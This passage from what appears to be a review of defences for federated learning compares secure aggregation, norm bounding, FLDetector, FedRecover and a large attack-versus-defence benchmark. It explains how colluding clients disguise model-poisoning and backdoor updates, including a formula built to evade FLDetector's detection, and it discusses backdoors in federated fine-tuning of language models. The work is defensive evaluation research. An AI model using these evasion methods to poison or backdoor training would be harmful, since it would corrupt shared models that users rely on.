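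FoolsGold's results support this interpretation. It reduces a client's weight only when the client's updates resemble those of other clients, and it lost fewer points than plain averaging on all six datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and HAR, it lost about 10 points or fewer. If the attackers' updates had differed from one another as much as honest clients' updates do, FoolsGold would have had little basis for reducing their weights.

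Whether malicious clients communicate matters to a server's operator. Clients that don't communicate can't average away their noise, send identical copies, or agree to split into groups when a defence changes. But they can still push the model in the same direction, and the operator can't find them by looking for messages between devices.

*XFED* doesn't test a version in which each client picks its own random direction. Such a test would show how much of the damage comes from the shared plan.

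### What secure aggregation hides

Most of the defences compared here also assume that the server can see each client's update. Many systems deliberately prevent this, because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describes the usual method of secure aggregation, in which clients hide their updates behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number $s_{ij}$, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. With three clients, the masks are

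$$r_1=s_{12}+s_{13},\qquad r_2=-s_{12}+s_{23},\qquad r_3=-s_{13}-s_{23}.$$

Suppose the clients want to send 2, 3 and 4, and their secrets are $s_{12}=5$, $s_{13}=-1$ and $s_{23}=7$. The masks are then 4, 2 and −6, and the server receives 6, 5 and −2. The server learns nothing useful from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 9, the correct total.

A server that receives only this total can't calculate distances between updates, sort the values of a parameter, or measure how similar two clients are. That rules out Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust in their ordinary forms. The server can still measure the loss of the combined model, but it can't identify which client caused an increase. Rules that need only weighted sums, such as Pillutla and colleagues' version of the geometric median, can still be used if clients apply their weights honestly.

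Norm bounding needs less information, but the server still has to verify that each hidden update is short enough. In RoFL, a protocol by Burkhalter and colleagues, each client sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the length limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. The server checks each proof and also checks that the masks add up to the value it uses to remove them, which takes less work than checking every mask separately. The size of the proofs grows logarithmically with the size of the update, but the time to create and check them grows linearly.

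Deshmukh reports that Burkhalter and colleagues found that a well-chosen limit works against various backdoor attacks. It works less well if the attacker controls many clients or targets inputs that are rare in the training data.

RoFL therefore suits the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. Corrupted clients that make up a share $r$ of a round can move the average by at most $r\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length limit, even if they all push in the same direction. That is $0.0001\tau$ in an average round if 0.01% of clients are corrupted, but $0.2\tau$ if 20% are. At 20%, the server can't look for the colluders, because their updates meet the length limit and secure aggregation hides how similar they are.

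## How well have the defences been tested against collusion and disguise?

Most of the evidence for a defence comes from the researchers who designed it, and they also choose the data, the attacks and the share of corrupted clients. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these choices in 50 papers that propose defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same papers, described six pitfalls and re-tested three defences.

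Neither study explains how the 50 papers were chosen. The earlier one describes them as work from the past five years, and the later one calls them "top-tier". Newer defences such as FedLAW and EnCAgg appeared too late to be included in either study. Shejwalkar also co-designed Min-Max and Min-Sum, which both studies count among the strong attacks that other researchers neglect.

| Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers |
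|---|---|
| Relying on a dataset that is easy to defend (MNIST) | about 30% |
| Giving all clients similar data | about 50% |
| Using a slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| Testing only small federations | 76% |
| Using only simple attacks | about 40% |
| Reporting only the shared model's overall accuracy | 96% |

Some of these shares are less reliable than they look. In 2023, Khan and colleagues wrote that 30% of the papers base most of their conclusions on MNIST, but according to the 2025 summary, about 30% use only MNIST. In their published list, 35 of the 50 papers use MNIST and only seven use it alone. The figure for simple attacks has a similar problem. Fourteen papers, or 28%, list only simple attacks such as random noise, flipped labels and reversed updates. Adding six papers whose only other test was a backdoor raises the share to 40%.

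Designers rarely tested collusion and disguise together. Only 17 of the 50 papers on the same list include LIE, inner-product manipulation, Min-Max, Min-Sum, the mimic attack or one of Fang and colleagues' attacks. Three include Min-Max or Min-Sum, and one, the bucketing paper by Karimireddy and colleagues, includes the mimic attack. Some of the other papers could not have included any of these attacks, because Krum and the trimmed mean are older than all of them.

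The list also wrongly gives random noise as the attack Yin and colleagues tested, when they tested flipped labels, and it omits the scaled reversed gradient that Blanchard and colleagues used against Krum. These errors don't change the general picture, since all three attacks are simple.

### Re-testing three defences

How well the trimmed mean appears to work depends heavily on the dataset, and a paper that tested it only on MNIST would have reported a success. With a fifth of the clients running Fang and colleagues' attack, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

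The way researchers divide the data among clients also affects the results. Fang and colleagues' method forms one group of clients per class, gives each group extra examples of its class, and divides each group's data at random among its clients. Clients in the same group therefore hold similar data, whereas a Dirichlet split makes every client's data different. On Fashion-MNIST, at the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with Fang and colleagues' split and 86% with the Dirichlet split when nobody attacked. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, Khan and colleagues measured 75% and 59%. Under the attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tailored to the trimmed mean, accuracy with the Dirichlet split was 51%. The two settings are not matched for overall unevenness, but Fang and colleagues' split gave higher accuracy only under attack.

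The slow-algorithm pitfall, by contrast, exaggerates the danger. FedRecover, which proposes a method for repairing a poisoned model after training, reported that an attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. In its experiments, clients took one gradient step per round for 2,000 rounds. With several steps per round and better settings, Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced accuracy by two points. A slow baseline gives attackers more time and makes a new defence look more necessary than it is.

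#### An attack made for FLDetector

To get past FLDetector, which compares each update with a prediction, Khan and colleagues designed an attacker that makes the same prediction and sends it with a small addition:

$$g_t=g_{t-1}+\hat H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})+P.$$

Here $\hat H_t$ estimates how the gradient changes as the model moves, and $P$ points in a harmful direction. The length of $P$ is the average prediction error across clients, so the attacker deviates about as much as an ordinary client. The table shows FLDetector's results when 20% of clients ran this attack.

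| Dataset | One step per round: attackers missed | One step: honest clients removed | Several steps: attackers missed | Several steps: honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first MNIST case, the defence helps the attacker. With 100 clients, it removes 36 of the 80 honest ones and none of the 20 attackers, whose share rises from 20% to 31%. But Khan and colleagues report only detection rates for this attack, not how much the undetected updates reduce accuracy. An attacker who stays this close to an honest prediction may do little harm.

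FLDetector also missed every attacker when Khan and colleagues tested it without the adaptive attack on FEMNIST, with noise added to the images or labels. They attribute the failure to natural differences between FEMNIST clients. But FLDetector's designers had already used FEMNIST, so the added noise may be part of the reason.

#### Recovery with perfect knowledge

FedRecover stores every client's updates during training. If the server later discovers an attack, it estimates the updates that honest clients would have sent while training a clean model, and asks them for real updates only occasionally. On MNIST, FedRecover raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below that of a model trained only with honest clients. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered models were 11 and 19 points below the same baseline.

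Most of the original tests assumed that the server had identified every attacker before recovery. Khan and colleagues tested recovery on FEMNIST without this assumption. When the server missed 10% of attackers and wrongly excluded 10% of honest clients, recovery reached 74%, compared with 82% for honest training. When both error rates were 50%, it reached 59%, only two points above the poisoned model.

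Even without an attack during recovery, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while the simpler method of forty rounds of ordinary training with honest clients reached about 80% with the same number of real updates. The original paper's claim therefore held on easy datasets but not on harder ones.

### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two training algorithms and both similar and uneven client data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the defences, when clients took one gradient step per round. The uneven data came from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$.

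| Attack | MNIST: similar data | MNIST: uneven data | CIFAR-10: similar data | CIFAR-10: uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Reversed updates | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| LIE | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
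| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Mimic | 95.9 | 91.2 | 67.5 | 56.5 |

The MNIST columns strongly support the claim that differences between honest clients make disguise easier. LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum do little harm when clients have similar data, but are the three most damaging attacks when the data differ. Testing only on similar data would have made them look less dangerous than random noise. The effect is much weaker on CIFAR-10.

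LIE is almost harmless on CIFAR-10, which seems to contradict the results of Baruch and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula that sets the size of the shift. The formula gives a small $z$ when few clients are corrupted. For example, with 20 clients, four of them corrupted, it gives

$$\Phi(z)=\frac{20-11}{20-4}=0.5625,\qquad z\approx0.16,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Baruch and colleagues had used $z=1$ in their CIFAR-10 test. Two papers can both report that a defence withstood LIE even though one attack was six times as strong as the other.

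The benchmark also compares the defences, as the table below shows. The first four number columns give accuracy averaged over the eight attacks in the previous table, again with one step per round. The last column gives how often targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, succeeded on MNIST, averaged over both training algorithms and both kinds of data.

| Defence | MNIST: similar | MNIST: uneven | CIFAR-10: similar | CIFAR-10: uneven | Targeted attacks succeed |
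|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 | 76.7 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 32.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 | 42.4 |
| Bulyan | 69.8 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52.1 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 24.2 | 81.2 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
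| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 18.8 |
| Norm bounding | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 75.6 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 22.2 |

#### Which claims held

Divide-and-Conquer again beat the older rules when clients had similar data, and was again weak when their data differed. FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks in all four settings, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Dao and colleagues rule out giving the server such data in their BackFed benchmark. Among the defences other than FLTrust, FoolsGold did best on uneven MNIST data, but its settings didn't suit CIFAR-10 and those runs failed with errors.

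With uneven data, the older distance-based rules (Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan) were all less accurate than plain averaging on both datasets. It is unclear from the averages how much of this shortfall the attacks caused, because these rules also lose accuracy on uneven data when every client is honest. All three defended against targeted attacks much better than plain averaging did, and Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum for this use.

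Bucketing improved Krum in the tests of Karimireddy and colleagues but made it much worse here. Bucket size may be the reason, since Krum's guarantee does not cover bucketing if a fifth of the clients are corrupted.

In the benchmark, norm bounding barely reduced the success of targeted attacks, whereas Burkhalter and colleagues had found that a well-chosen norm limit works against various backdoors. The two findings can both be true if the benchmark's limit was too high.

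Colluders who split a backdoor trigger into pieces did worse than clients who all planted the whole trigger. Averaged over defences, algorithms and data splits, the split trigger succeeded 40% of the time on MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% and 74% for the whole trigger. Splitting may still help against a particular defence.

The two research groups disagree about which untargeted attack is strongest. Khan and colleagues found that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack generally damaged the trimmed mean more than Fang and colleagues' attack did. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than Min-Max on CIFAR-10, by 14 to 21 points in the two columns above. However, the studies didn't compare the same pair of attacks, because the benchmark used the version of Fang and colleagues' attack aimed at Krum, and Min-Max isn't tailored to any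 rule. A defence designer who wants a hard test needs both Fang and colleagues' attack and those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

### What averages hide

Average accuracy across attacks is a suitable measure if the server faces a randomly chosen attack, but real attackers can choose. Suppose one defence keeps 95% accuracy against seven attacks and falls to 10% against an eighth, while another keeps 80% against all eight. The first has the higher average, 84%, but an attacker who knows about the eighth attack can reduce its accuracy to 10%. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, Krum averaged 77.2%, but its worst result was 10.0%.

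The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. Adding a harmless attack raises every defence's score, and including three versions of one attack gives it three times the weight. Min-Max and Min-Sum have almost the same effect in most columns of the benchmark, so the average effectively counts one attack twice.

Averaging over defences can similarly hide an attack's success against one of them. Under the mimic attack on uneven MNIST data, accuracy averages 91.2% over 17 defences, which makes the attack seem negligible. That average could include 16 defences at 94.6% and one at 37.3%, the accuracy Karimireddy and colleagues measured for Krum under this attack. Their data was much more uneven, though, and Krum would have done poorly even without the attack.

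Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it can understate an attack that mainly hurts people with unusual data. Khan and colleagues trained with the trimmed mean on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many images as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48%, a smaller drop than the fall from 71% to 43% on the balanced dataset. But the average of the ten per-class accuracies fell from 52% to 27%. Accuracy on the common class was still 64.3% under attack, while the average for the nine rare classes dropped from about 48% to 23%.

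Accuracy also varies between clients. On FEMNIST, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy under attack was 66%, but most clients' accuracy was lower. Only two of the 50 papers report results for individual clients.

### Telling the server how many attackers there are

Many defences need an upper limit on the number of corrupted clients. In experiments, researchers know the true number and usually give it to the server. A real server has to guess, and the defence can fail badly if the guess is too low.

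In the earlier example of the trimmed mean, 20 of 100 clients sent very low values, and deleting 20 values from each end limited the error to about 0.42 standard deviations. If the server deletes only ten from each end, ten corrupted values remain among the 80 that it averages. If each is ten standard deviations below the honest mean, the result is about 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the attackers can double the error by sending values about twice as extreme. (These figures assume normally distributed honest values.)

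Overestimating the number of attackers is safer but reduces accuracy. A server that prepares for 40 attackers among 100 clients keeps only 20 values per parameter, even if every client is honest. Zeno's bound also becomes much weaker when the server discards far more clients than are corrupted. A test that uses the exact number of attackers avoids both problems.

Because clients are selected at random, the number of corrupted clients varies from round to round, so even a server that has the overall total can't determine the exact number in a given round. In most of FedRecover's original tests, the server had even more information, namely which clients were the attackers. Defences such as FoolsGold and FedCut don't need the number, so they avoid this advantage, but researchers can still tune their other settings on the same attacks they report.

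### Which tests each defence has had

The next table summarises the tests that each defence's designers ran. The entries for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and bucketing rely partly on the list by Khan and colleagues. "No" means the designers did not test the case. A dash means the available evidence doesn't show whether they tested it. "n/a" marks defences that ignore the losses clients report.

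| Defence | Independent corruption | Colluders with nearly the same update | Colluders in several groups | Mimicry | False reported losses | Attack designed for this defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Yes | – | – | – | n/a | – |
| Median, trimmed mean | Yes | – | – | – | n/a | – |
| Bulyan | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | – |
| Divide-and-Conquer | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | Yes |
| Bucketing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | n/a | – |
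| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | n/a | – |
| ARFL | Yes | Weakness conceded | – | – | Weakness conceded | – |
| FedLAW | Yes | Yes | – | – | Small lies only | – |
| Loss-trend detection | One client | No | No | – | One client | – |
| Zeno | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | – |
| ERR and LFR | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | – |
| FLTrust | Yes | Yes | – | – | n/a | – |
| Loss-based clustering | Yes | – | – | – | n/a | – |
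| REFD | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | – |
| FoolsGold | Yes | Yes | – | – | n/a | Yes |
| Four-pronged defence | – | Yes | – | No | n/a | – |
| FedCut | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked example | n/a | – |
| EnCAgg | – | Yes | – | – | n/a | Yes |

Defences are often tested against the simplest form of collusion, in which all the colluders send nearly the same update, but this is also the easiest form for a similarity check to detect. The designs of FoolsGold, the four-pronged defence and FedCut all suggest that colluders should vary their updates, but only Fung and colleagues tested a version of this, using two Sybils that added opposite noise.

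Researchers have studied false loss reports the least. No published test of the three defences in the table that rely on client reports has several clients reporting a loss far below the honest range. Parsa and colleagues came closest, with 80 malicious clients, but let each one misstate its loss by at most one standard deviation.

A "Yes" in the last column doesn't rule out a stronger attack, and a defence's designers have little incentive to spend months trying to break it.

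### Do the results apply to language models?

Nearly all the accuracy figures come from image classifiers with 10 to 100 classes. At least six of the 50 papers listed by Khan and colleagues use text data, such as news articles, tweets and Shakespeare, although Khan and colleagues write that the papers rely exclusively on image classification. Much of the work on text involves classifying short passages, which is closer to classifying images than to generating language.

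Khan and colleagues' own language test used questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word, with 342,477 users as clients, 50 of whom the server drew in each of 1,500 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, Fang and colleagues' attack did serious damage. With less than 5% malicious, it had no effect even on plain averaging. (Elsewhere in the paper they put this limit at 2%.)

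They contrast this with the image and shopping datasets of Shejwalkar and colleagues, where plain averaging lost accuracy with only 0.01% of clients corrupted. The difference isn't due to corrupted clients taking part too rarely, because if 1% of the Stack Overflow clients are corrupted, at least one takes part in about 39% of rounds, or nearly 600 rounds. The attack was probably too gentle, because Fang and colleagues designed it to get past robust rules, while a single huge update is enough against plain averaging. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and may have limited the damage. The test is therefore weak evidence of how safe plain averaging is for language models.

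Fine-tuning differs further because it starts from a large model that already works. Clients often train only a small set of added parameters, as in LoRA. The earlier argument about distances in many dimensions still applies as long as the number of trained parameters is large. Disguise could even be easier than in training from scratch, because reversed updates are easiest to hide when the shared gradient is short, and in fine-tuning it may be short from the beginning.

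These are reasons to expect the same kinds of failure, but neither they nor the image results predict how much damage an attack would do. The damage already varies severalfold between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an untargeted attack on a language model might make its text slightly worse, which classification accuracy measures poorly. Backdoors are a greater concern because a model can produce a harmful answer to one rare phrase while its average loss on ordinary text stays the same. Claims that a defence protects federated fine-tuning need to be tested on that task.

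### What a sound test would contain

Khan and colleagues recommend testing defences with harder and naturally divided datasets, fast training algorithms, both large and small federations, and strong attacks, including adaptive ones. They also recommend reporting results for individual clients and classes. The problems described here suggest further requirements, most of which are easy to meet.

Researchers should show that an attack works before crediting a defence with stopping it. They can do this by publishing the size of the shift and the damage under plain averaging and at least one weak aggregation rule. They should also report each defence's accuracy on the same uneven data with no attack, because otherwise accuracy lost by discarding honest clients looks like damage caused by attackers.

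To measure the effect of collusion, the same number of clients should run the same attack twice. In one run they pool their data and agree on an update, and in the other each client uses only its own data and chooses its own direction. The colluding run should include identical updates, varied copies, several groups, mimicry and clients that behave honestly until late in training. If the defence uses reported losses, some colluders should report losses far below the honest range while sending LIE-style updates.

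Some runs should give the server a wrong estimate of the number of attackers, such as half or twice the true number. If the server holds clean data, some of those data should come from a different source than the clients' data or lack a class. Researchers should publish the results for every combination tested, identify the worst case for each defence, and report both the detection rate and the damage done by undetected attackers. Someone other than a defence's designers should try to break it, using its code and a fixed amount of computing time.
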